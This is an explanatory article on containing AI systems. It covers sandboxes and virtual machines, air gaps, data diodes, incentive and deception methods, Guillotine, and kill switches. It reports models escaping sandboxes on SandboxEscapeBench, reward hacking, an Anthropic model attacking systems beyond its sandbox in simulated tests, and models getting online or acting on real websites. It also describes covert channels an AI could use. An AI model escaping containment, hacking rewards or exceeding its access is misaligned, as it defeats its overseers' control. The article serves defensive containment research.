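# Containing AI systems: sandboxes, physical isolation, incentives, and the plan to make an AI think it has won

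## What it means to contain an AI system

Containing an AI system means keeping it from affecting anything outside a chosen boundary, except through outputs that its operators allow. Researchers also call this boxing or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat the three terms as synonyms. Its main use is to test a capable system whose behavior the developer cannot yet predict, so that any mistakes stay inside the boundary. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a tool for this testing period and expect lasting safety to come from other approaches, such as building systems that accept correction by their makers.

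A company might run a capable AI system on servers in a sealed machine room and ask it to find a cheaper catalyst for making fertiliser. A chemist at a terminal next door types questions and reads the answers. She is the operator, the person who runs a contained system or reads what it produces. The terminal is the output channel, the route by which answers reach people. The servers are separated from outside networks by an air gap, which means that no cable or radio link connects them. The system's programs run on the servers inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that gives them no access to the rest of the machine or network.

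An air gap alone does not protect the test data or the hardware, as Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) point out in *The AGI Containment Problem*. Even without a network connection, the system in the machine room might still alter the log that the chemist uses to check its work, or leave something in the servers' low-level software that survives the end of the test. They argue that a proper container also has to protect the logs, make runs repeatable, return the hardware to a clean state and shut the system down if it misbehaves. The terminal has to stay too, because although removing it would make the room safer, the chemist could then not get a catalyst from the system.

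### Agents, tasks and scores

Most containment today concerns the training and testing of models that work as agents. An agent gets a goal and a computer. It issues a command or a mouse click, sees the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or runs out of time. In his newsletter *Import AI 436* (November 2025), Jack Clark describes OSGym, academic software for running agents this way in large numbers. Researchers set up a copy of an operating system with the programs and files a task needs, and reset it before each attempt so that every attempt starts from the same state. The agent operates the copy mostly from screenshots, and the software scores the outcome against set criteria. In one experiment, the researchers ran 1,024 copies on more than 200 tasks, at 10 to 25 steps each, for about $43.

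Developers report a model's score in testing, but in training they use it to change the model through reinforcement learning, which makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. The designer may not have thought of every way to earn a high score. When a model fools the training process into giving it the reward without doing the task, developers call it reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including reward hacking.

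An AI system can break out of its sandbox because doing so raises its score, even if nobody gave it the goal of escaping. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable system trained only to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers. It explores the game thoroughly and treats bugs as a normal part of its world. One bug lets it write the largest number that the game's score field can hold. The software around the game might accept a larger number, so the system looks for flaws there too, and each breakout raises the score by orders of magnitude. It ends up running on an ordinary server, where it might discover the internet and all the other Mario games with low scores.

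That was a thought experiment, but Anthropic has since deliberately produced something close to its first steps. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that were open to cheating. In later simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack the systems beyond it. Before that training, the model had done nothing as severe. Another language model faked every response from the outside world in these tests, so they are evidence of what the model was willing to do, but little evidence of whether it would have succeeded.

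Testing whether an AI system is safe to test may itself be unsafe. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's default is a hardened sandbox with no internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model. Unlike in the machine room, the model runs outside the sandbox, on the company's own servers, and the sandbox holds only the computer it works on. An escape in this setting means that the model's actions reach systems they should not, even if the model doesn't copy itself anywhere. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such cases.

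### Barriers, incentives and false beliefs

Barriers are the obvious way to keep the system in the machine room. A barrier is anything that makes leaving impossible or hard, whatever the system wants, such as the locked door, the missing cable or the sandbox. The great advantage of barriers is that the company can rely on them without knowing anything about the system's goals. But they have to hold everywhere at once, and the terminal is a gap that the company made deliberately.

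Incentives can help contain a system that is able to leave. They are whatever the system stands to gain or lose, by its own goals, from leaving or staying. Suppose the system wants computing time for its chemistry work, and the company grants an extra hour after each honest report and will end the project at the first sign of tampering. The system might then stay even behind fairly weak barriers. For this to work, the company has to be right about what the system wants, which is often what the test is meant to find out, and the system has to believe that the company will follow through.

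The company could also deceive the system about where it is. It might build a simulated world around the servers, including a fake internet with fake laboratories on it. If the system wrote to a rival laboratory, a program on a nearby server would write the reply. The system would not try to escape its real containment because it would not know where the boundary was. This works only as long as the system believes the deception, and the deception can itself cause harm. Anthropic suspects that telling its models they had no internet access, when they did, led them to doubt that the systems they saw were real. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake has less reason to be careful with them. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and to avoid claims about the environment.

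In practice, the methods depend on each other. If the barriers make an escape attempt unlikely to succeed, a modest reward may be enough to make staying the better choice, whereas without barriers the reward would have to be very large. An imitation internet is convincing only if the barriers block access to the real one. A false belief can also take the place of an incentive, since a system that thinks someone is watching may behave as if someone were.

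The later sections focus on the false victory, a plan in which operators stage a situation that leads a contained system to believe falsely that it has escaped or taken control. The operators hope that the system will then stop trying to get out and show through its behaviour why it wanted to win.

### From Lampson to Bostrom

Computer scientists faced this problem long before any AI needed containing. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the program's answer without any of the data reaching the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways the data could still get out. The program might write it to a file that the owner reads later. It might encode the data in the bill for its services, which Lampson called a legitimate channel. Or it might vary how heavily it uses the computer, in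 a pattern that another program can detect from the machine's performance. Lampson called this a covert channel because it isn't intended to carry information at all.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the program any contact with other programs. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. In his workable version, the customer decides everything the program feeds into either kind of channel, and the operating system enforces the decision, slowing the program down if necessary. A customer who finds this too burdensome can instead accept some leakage and limit the amount.

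Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* applies these terms to AI, giving the example of a system that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. The comparison works well for covert channels but poorly for the legitimate one, because Lampson's customer can work out in advance what the bill should be, while the chemist needs the system precisely because she can't work out what the report on the catalyst should contain. Lampson's leaky program also had an outside accomplice, its owner, but an AI system doesn't need one if it can win over the person who reads its answers.

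Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, based his objection on that reader in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could use superhuman machines safely inside rules or physical confinement. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He gave the example of a person shut in a house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner. He argued that, over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

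Vinge's argument is an analogy, and it depends on masters who act on advice they cannot fully check and a prisoner who can plan across a long exchange. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next, so a system under that rule would have less information to plan with. Still, LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes role-played games in which a person playing the AI often talked a human guard into releasing it, which gives Vinge some support.

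He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly inferior to an unrestricted one, so rivals would build the unrestricted one. Narrow output channels have the same drawback. Babcock and colleagues class containment as light, medium or heavy by how much it burdens the developer, and their example of heavy containment is a system that may answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Such a system would struggle to talk its way out, but it would also struggle to report a discovery such as a catalyst. Even much milder measures can burden developers. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that stricter security for its training and test environments had brought great cost and delay to its research.

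Most later writers start from the grouping in philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom separated methods that limit what an AI can do from methods that shape its goals, and listed four of the first kind: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. John Danaher describes them in detail for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Boxing can be physical, or it can restrict information, at the extreme to yes-or-no answers from a teletype. Stunting means giving the AI slow hardware, little memory or little data. Too much stunting leaves an ordinary dumb program, but a system that is stunted too little can overcome the handicap. Tripwires are monitors that end the project if they detect an attempted breach, a sudden gain in ability or a suspicious change in the system's internal processing.

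Bostrom's most detailed incentive proposal rewards the AI with secret number sequences, called tokens, that it values above everything else. The next token always carries 99% of the value the system could still obtain, so even a perfect long-term scheme could gain it only the remaining 1%. If misbehaving brings at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating brings less than 1%, cooperating is the better choice. Bostrom doubted that this would be enough, because the system might come to distrust the people who hold the tokens, or fear that someone else would replace them, and take precautions.

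Boxing and stunting are barriers, and tripwires back them up. Tripwires and incentives can both involve false beliefs, as Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 13* (2014) shows, though false beliefs are not listed as a separate method. Tripwires may include "honey pots", baits that tempt a dangerous system into revealing itself. Making an AI think it has won is in effect a very large honey pot. Bostrom's idea of anthropic capture is close to the incentive methods: an AI that suspects it is living in a simulation behaves as it thinks the simulators would reward. Grace cautions that capability control in general may only stall a dangerous system while someone less careful builds another.

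### Once a system has spread

Grace also quotes Brian Clegg, a reviewer of the book, who thought Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if need be at the power station. That is a fair point when the AI is in one machine room and someone knows where the switch is. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, Vermeer (2025) instead assumed an AI that had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice.

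One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a pulse at more than three quarters of peak strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for a first strike.

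Shutting down the internet looks little better. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all of it in time. Disabling the systems that route traffic and look up addresses would be more feasible, but a capable AI might manage without them, and the people fighting it would have to coordinate without the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only confine the AI, which would still have to be removed.

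Vermeer gives somewhat better odds to deploying other software against a dangerous AI system, either to use up the computing power it needs or to hunt it down, but he calls these tools highly speculative. Software capable of hunting down the system might need the same independence that made that system dangerous.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools "may not offer effective solutions" against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that prevention therefore matters most. Clark takes the paper to suggest that humanity, for now, could expect to lose such a fight. That is stronger than what Vermeer shows. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. He also thinks that countries that had planned together beforehand would have more options than one country acting alone. His finding covers the last stage of an escape,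 and he sets aside the question of how long local measures would keep working after a system left its machine room.

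## Sandboxed compute: isolation in software

Suppose the system in the machine room writes a program to simulate a catalyst. The company has to run that program without letting it access anything else on the server. Several kinds of isolation can do this, and they differ mainly in how much other software has to work correctly for the isolation to hold.

### From restricted processes to dedicated hardware

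A running program, or process, must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, for access to the disk, the network or another program's memory. It does this by making a system call. Linux has about 340 kinds of system call, which rely on tens of millions of lines of code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's guide. A mistake in that code may let a program take over the machine.

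The simplest sandbox is a process restricted to a list of permitted system calls. It relies on the list being right and on the kernel handling every permitted call correctly. The list tends to be long because ordinary programs need many calls. The default filter in Docker, a popular program for running containers, blocks only 40 to 50 system calls.

A container also restricts what the program can see. The program gets its own files, network connections and list of running processes, as if it had the machine to itself. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in the kernel exposes them all. For this reason MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security flaws, considers containers generally weaker than virtual machines. Some sandboxes reduce the risk by putting a smaller kernel between the program and the real one. One of these, gVisor, handles about 200 kinds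 of system call (requests to the kernel) itself and uses only about 70 kinds from the real kernel. An attacker then has to find a flaw in gVisor and also a way through the real kernel using only those 70. The extra layer slows programs down, especially those that read and write a lot of data.

A virtual machine is an imitation computer with its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, divides the real hardware among them, and the processor stops each one from reading the others' memory. A program that takes over the kernel inside its virtual machine still controls only that virtual machine. To escape, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor, in the software that imitates disks and network cards, or in the processor. There is far less code to attack here than in a full kernel, but *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) notes that AI agents have already found new bugs in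 virtual machines.

Virtual machines on one server still share its processor, so Lampson's covert channels remain possible between them. Dedicated hardware removes the sharing by giving the untrusted program its own processor cores or its own computer. The company then has to trust the chips, their built-in software and whatever connects them to other machines.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, chooses among these layers according to risk. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which AISI released in August 2025, offers containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. In its guidance, AISI considers separately which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the model can reach over the network. Strong protection in one area does not make up for weak protection in another, since an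 agent in a perfect virtual machine with an open internet connection can still send out any secret it can read.

### The requirements of 2016 and 2017

Babcock and colleagues reviewed the available tools in 2016, when the AI systems they worried about did not exist. They set six requirements for a container. It should keep trustworthy logs, make runs repeatable and allow a clean reset of the hardware. It should also close every channel the developers did not intend, including radio interference and deleted files that remain on a disk. The system inside should be unable to remove or study its tripwires, and tests running side by side should be unable to pass information to each other. No software met all six requirements, but they thought developers could meet them with existing tools and a few additions.

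They found a weakness in each tool. A program written without any network commands should be unable to use the network, but common programming languages allow memory-corrupting mistakes that an attacker can exploit. Safer languages help, but researchers had already shown that a program could make memory chips malfunction. People were still finding new flaws in both operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines. Even an air gap could fail if a developer plugged something in to get around a technical problem.

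Their answer was defence in depth, in which the system can attack an outer layer only after breaking the inner ones. Alarms in the outer layers would let developers shut the system down while it was still attacking the next layer. This helps only if the layers fail for different reasons. Two nested containers share a kernel, so a single kernel flaw may defeat both. Babcock and colleagues' 2017 guidelines therefore recommend combining tools from different categories.

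The guidelines also gave a bleaker view of the tools. In the previous two years, critical flaws had been discovered in every major sandboxing and virtualization product the researchers examined. They saw no reason to think any of these products would ever hold a system smarter than people. They also raised practical problems that the earlier paper had treated briefly or not at all. Sandboxes were designed for one machine, while a large AI needs many connected machines. Graphics processors, which do most of an AI's calculation, need complicated software with deep access to the hardware. And developers might switch off a tripwire that kept giving false alarms.

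Testers now avoid some of this difficulty by running the model outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does in its cybersecurity tests. In AISI's toolkit, a trusted program passes the model's commands into the sandbox, so the graphics processors can stay outside too. This setup makes sense while the danger lies in the commands, but it doesn't protect against a model that could attack the servers it runs on.

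### Guillotine

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) designed a hypervisor to contain the model itself, assuming that the AI is hostile and will study its container to find a way out.

Ordinary processors run the hypervisor and its guests on the same cores, where each can leave traces that the other can find. Guillotine would use a new kind of computer with separate model cores and hypervisor cores. No wiring would connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the model could not read it directly. The hypervisor cores could pause the model, inspect or change its memory, and erase anything it had hidden in the processor. They could also lock the memory so that the model could not add new code to itself while running.

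The model would reach disks, networks and graphics processors only through "ports", where the hypervisor could check and record each request. When connecting to another computer, Guillotine would announce that it held a potentially dangerous AI. It would refuse connections from other Guillotine systems, to stop contained models from improving one another.

The design has six levels of isolation, and the last three are physical:

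| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model runs normally, through monitored ports |
| Probation | Administrators limit its inputs or outputs, or record more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but stays powered for examination |
| Offline | The power goes off and the cables disconnect, reversibly |
| Decapitation | The cables are damaged, so someone must replace them before a restart |
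| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

Seven administrators would share control, with three votes needed to tighten the isolation and five to loosen it. A model that persuaded four of them could not get a restriction lifted, and the other three could still impose a harsher one. Any three administrators could also destroy the equipment. The hypervisor and the control console would exchange regular signals, and the system would go offline if these stopped. Mickens and colleagues want laws that require dangerous models to run on such a system, and they want inspectors to check that the kill switches work.

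Guillotine is a proposal, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements. Some components exist, such as tamper-resistant casings and hypervisors with mathematical proofs of correctness, but Guillotine would also need custom processors. It could slow models considerably, since even their requests to graphics processors would go through the hypervisor. A larger gap is the detector that is supposed to recognise when a model has gone rogue. Much of the system's response depends on this detector, but the design treats it as fully trusted and leaves others to work out how it would function.

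After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their sandboxes, Mickens told the Harvard Gazette (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026) that a year earlier some people had dismissed containment work as guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". He said that enforcing rules on misbehaving models would still require new software and hardware.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a less ambitious design and measures its effect on performance. Airlock gives each agent's virtual machine a companion that handles all its network and storage traffic. Each runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from other software. In tests, file operations and small network messages slowed by less than 15%. Network capacity fell by half or more, which the researchers say has little effect on typical agent tasks. These figures suggest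 that developers could use stronger isolation without slowing typical tasks much, but they don't measure how long the isolation would hold against a capable agent.

### Measuring escapes

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues suggested putting a security researcher in the AI's place to see whether the researcher could get out. By 2026 it was possible to test AI models directly. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks from the University of Oxford and AISI. Each task puts an agent in a container inside a virtual machine. The agent has to get out of the container and read a file in the virtual machine. If it succeeds, the virtual machine still separates it from the real computer.

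Each container has a deliberate weakness of a known kind. The agent knows it must escape, but not what the weakness is. An expert rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5. The six easiest, at levels 1 and 2, involve careless settings or excessive permissions and would each take a professional at most half an hour. The harder ones mostly require exploiting known flaws in the container software or the kernel. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

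The large models escaped easily at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time and Opus 4.5 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

These scores depend on persistence as well as skill. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below its predecessor, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before using up its tokens. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A model that gives up or declines to continue will look safer than its abilities would suggest.

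The most practical finding was that a badly configured container may provide no effective isolation, even if its code is perfect. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that such mistakes arise easily in hastily built tests and prototypes. The benchmark's developers made some themselves, and during development models found four ways out that nobody had planned, two of them through default login settings in the virtual machine.

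The scores were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts, including all those the earlier models had failed. In each of its 14 failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, which the researchers attribute to the model's own attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about 30 attempts. These newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit, so the improvement isn't all due to better models. Still, developers can't assume that an attacker or a runaway agent will keep to a small token limit.

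Correct settings are therefore necessary but no longer enough to contain the strongest models, which may also escape through a known flaw that nobody has patched. Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on Docker alone. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it. The benchmark cannot measure how well that would work, because it plants known weaknesses in containers and includes no one watching for an attack. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) found no equivalent test of agents in stronger sandboxes, such as gVisor or small virtual machines.

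In a cybersecurity test, breaking out of an average Linux container may be easier than the assigned task, such as finding a flaw in a carefully checked encryption library. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) concludes that the test environment must be more secure than whatever the agent has to attack.

### Proving that the code is correct

Testing can find flaws in a sandbox but cannot show that none remain. A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of mistake in the code it covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites seL4, published in 2009 as the first industrial-strength, general-purpose operating system with a proof that its code was correct. Mickens and colleagues want a similar proof for Guillotine's hypervisor, which they keep simple. In 2025 they described such proofs as notoriously laborious, but worth the effort given the danger.

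*Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) makes the narrower proposal of checking sandbox code for arithmetic mistakes before a model goes inside. Blain works for a company that sells this kind of verification. For example, a program might calculate how much memory to reserve for a list of 16-byte items and store the result in a field that holds numbers up to 4,294,967,295. If there are too many items, the total wraps round to a small number, like a car's odometer passing its limit, so the program reserves too little memory and data spills into places it shouldn't reach.

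Blain's tool, COBALT, writes the conditions for this overflow as a formula. A solver then either finds a number of items that causes the overflow or proves that none exists. If the program accepts at most 268,435,455 items, the largest total is 4,294,967,280, which fits, so the solver can prove that this overflow is impossible.

COBALT has found mistakes in real software, including NASA flight code and the encryption library wolfSSL, whose developers confirmed the report the same day and fixed the code. None of Blain's four case studies was an AI sandbox. Blain argues that such a check could have caught the flaw that let Mythos escape from a test sandbox in April 2026, but this assumes the flaw was an arithmetic mistake, which Anthropic has not said.

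A proof applies to the model of the code that the solver receives. Blain acknowledges that these formulas are small extracts, which may leave out the effects of the compiler or other parts of the program. Proving a whole kernel correct would close much of that gap, but the proof would still rest on assumptions about the hardware. It also wouldn't prevent the easiest escapes in SandboxEscapeBench, because those containers had permissions they should never have had, and correct code would still have applied those settings.

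### Restricting what the system knows

Some people think boxing is easier than this effort suggests, and that developers should focus less on strengthening the sandbox and more on controlling the data. They would train the system only on material that would be the same in a universe with different physics and no humans, such as abstract mathematics. They would also remove clocks, network access and sources of randomness, so that no information about the outside world could enter while the system ran. Occasional hardware errors would remain, but a system cannot learn about people from random noise. The system would then have no evidence of operators to deceive or an internet to reach. Making a program fully predictable need not slow it much, so even selfish developers might accept these restrictions.

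Babcock and colleagues saw some promise in withholding information from a contained system. Their 2017 guidelines suggest keeping psychology, negotiation and manuals for the system's own hardware out of its data. Developers control everything a contained system learns from, so hiding things from it should be easier than keeping secrets in ordinary software. SandboxEscapeBench offers a little support too. Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks when the researchers told it what kind of weakness the container had, although GPT-5 gained little from the same information once it had enough tokens to explore.

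But a system that can experiment may still learn about its surroundings, as the imagined Mario player did by exploring bugs in its game. Even abstract problems contain hints about the people who chose them and the technology those people use. The proposal also does not fit current language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Removing every implicit reference to people from that writing would be extremely hard.

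The more serious objection is that the restriction makes the system less useful, even if it doesn't make it slower. A system that knows only abstract mathematics could prove theorems, but to help cure cancer it would need to know a great deal about human biology, and to design a better computer chip it would need to know how existing factories work and what customers want. Babcock and colleagues found the same conflict in safety research, because a system cannot learn what people value without learning things that would help it to manipulate them. The company in the machine room could keep its system from learning about the chemist, but it could hardly keep it from learning chemistry. To design a catalyst that a real factory can use, the system would also need to know what that factory can buy, build and run.

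## Physical isolation and the outputs that must still get through

A sandbox can fail because of a flaw in its code or a mistake in its settings. Physical isolation leaves out the network connection altogether, so it can hold even against a system that finds software flaws better than any person. The remaining risk comes from the people who go in and out of the machine room, and from the terminal where the chemist reads the answers.

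### Air gaps, shielded rooms and one-way links

People can defeat an air gap by carrying devices across it. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers had no internet connection. It most likely got in on a removable drive. An AI system could get something out in the same way if a technician brought a laptop into the machine room to install an update and then took it home. Sites that depend on an air gap therefore also need rules about what people carry in and out, such as banning phones and destroying any disk that has been inside.

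Removing the cables does not stop radio waves. A shielded room weakens radio signals in both directions with a continuous layer of metal in its walls, floor, ceiling and door. Computers also give off heat, sound and stray radio waves, which could serve as covert channels. For the company with the catalyst, these channels are probably a smaller worry than the terminal, because somebody usually has to place a receiver nearby, and a contained system may have no accomplice to do so.

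A one-way data link, or data diode, carries information in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light detector at the other, with no hardware for sending anything back, so no command can reverse it. An inward link could bring the system new chemistry papers while carrying nothing out. An outward link could deliver its reports without letting it see how the chemist reacted, which would make it hard to steer her over a long exchange. One-way links are awkward to use because the receiver can't ask for missing data, so the sender has to repeat things to be safe. A company that installs one link in each direction has rebuilt a two-way connection, although it can inspect each direction separately.

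People who control the power supply can stop the system whatever state its software is in, which is why Guillotine's harshest levels cut the electricity. This works only if the system can't reach the switch and someone authorized to use it is available.

Control of staff matters just as much. A company can require two people to be present for any change to the cables or disks, a rule armed forces use for nuclear weapons. It can also deny machine room keys to the people who read the system's answers, which limits what the system can gain by winning one of them over.

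### Cutting models off from the live internet

Air-gapping a whole data centre would be expensive. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту*, cites the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who said that research teams would in effect have to move into data centres in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler was unsure that the safety gain would justify the cost for a company that did it alone. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each took the narrower step of cutting certain models off from the live internet.

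*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended live web access for its internal evaluations after its models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

Anthropic had already built a classifier, a program that checks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find that models had taken advantage of incorrect settings in some sandboxes, but without compromising anything outside. Removing live internet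 access makes such mistakes less dangerous because a model has nothing outside the sandbox to reach.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without the live internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the internet's security. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the models now work with a stored version of the web, and Сизов adds that they also get simulated versions.

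A stored web works rather like an inward data diode. The information comes in beforehand, and nothing the model does can reach the real site. But the pages go out of date, and a stored page can't respond to an order or a form, so training a model to use a shop or a booking system requires a simulated one. The change also shows that there are options between an open connection and full physical isolation. Сизов notes that staff at leading laboratories had insisted training in sandboxes cut off from the internet was practically impossible.

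OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three layers around its research models: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a boundary of network and cloud controls that blocks the whole computer cluster from the internet. Monitors read everything the most advanced models produce, and if one detects that a model has got online, it calls the security team and stops the job automatically. The fullest press account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

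OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models attack these layers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists their findings, which include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A virtual machine alone was therefore not enough against models this strong, which supports having an outer boundary. But network and cloud controls, unlike physical disconnection, can be misconfigured, and a wrong setting let one of OpenAI's models online on 20 September.

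### Halting a model within 35 seconds

If a barrier can fail, the company also needs a quick way to stop whatever gets past it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a rule that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September the alert came within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

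OpenAI's central system, Control Room, tracks all the jobs in which its research computers run a model, including training, testing and data processing. OpenAI promises that model output will stop within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The shared software that runs the models carries out the stop, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function. That software checks whether a job still has permission to run and stores the result briefly to avoid checking constantly. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35 seconds come from this stored permission, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The models also stop if Control Room breaks down, so a model couldn't keep running by simply crashing it.

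OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on a single mathematics problem. If each of them took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the halt. But the September delay was about 250 times as long, and nearly all of it came after the alert. A faster switch would help with that part of the delay, provided that a person or an automated system decides to use it.

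Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research computers. California's governor ordered state officials in September to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, and members of Congress have proposed similar laws. Stan reports that experts doubt a switch is enough, because large models run across many data centres so that no single failure stops them, and a company may not control every centre. Stopping a model also can't undo what it has already sent.

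Even at OpenAI, this isolation covers only the research stage. Before a public release, employees start to use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The company can't find out how useful the model is for real work without a step like this. OpenAI describes the step as a large change in risk and requires a safety review first. Once employees are using the model, the company relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour.

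### An AI that only answers questions

One way to use an isolated system is to let it only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, call such a system an Oracle AI. The system in the machine room is an oracle if it can affect the world only through the chemist's terminal, where it can recommend a catalyst but can't order the ingredients.

An oracle is easier to supervise than an agent because a person decides whether to act on each answer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The person reviewing its answers has limited time and knowledge. Suppose the system's report contains a 40-step procedure for making the catalyst, and step 31 has a side effect that no human chemist would foresee. If the chemist follows the procedure, the system has acted on the world through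 her. She could refuse every step she does not understand, but then she would get only catalysts she could nearly have found herself.

Limiting a system to answering questions also doesn't determine its goals. An oracle whose only goal was a high rate of correct answers would do better with easier questions, and it might word its replies to get them. Some later proposals change the incentive, for instance by rewarding the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Others leave its goals unchanged and narrow the output channel.

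### Counting the bits

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options. An answer chosen from N options can carry at most log₂ N bits. If the chemist asks which of four metals to try, the answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the system may instead write a page of 3,000 characters, stored at 8 bits each, the page can carry up to 24,000 bits, as much as 12,000 of those four-way choices.

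The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries only about one bit per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. By that estimate, a page that has to pass as normal prose still carries about 3,000 bits. That is enough for an argument, an offer or a short computer program, none of which would fit in 2 bits.

Twenty answers, each chosen from four options, carry 40 bits in total, which allows more than a trillion different sequences. A system that remembered its earlier answers could use such a sequence to pass a short message to someone who knew how to read it. The company can make this much harder by wiping the system's memory after each answer, as Lampson's rule against keeping information between calls would require. It should also release every answer after the same delay, since the time an answer takes to arrive can carry information.

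*Leakproofing the Singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2012) proposes limiting both the system's answers and the questions people ask it. The system would choose from short lists of answers that people had written in advance. People would ask it only "safe questions", which they could in principle answer without its help, given enough time, so they could check its answers.

The catalyst problem can sometimes take this form. Suppose the chemist has 1,000 candidate materials and can test one per day. Testing them all would take almost three years. The system needs to output only about 10 bits to identify the best candidate, and she can check its choice the next day. If the system's answer is deceptive, she loses a day. Few containment methods have such a good ratio of benefit to risk.

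It works because she already had the list. A material nobody has thought of has to be described, and a way of making it needs a longer description.

Even where the method fits, restricting the system to a few bits does not limit the consequences of its answer. If it is asked whether a reactor is safe to heat, a wrong one-bit "yes" could kill everyone in the building. Yampolskiy's second condition, that people can check the answer, protects against this only if they check before acting.

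### The AI-box experiment

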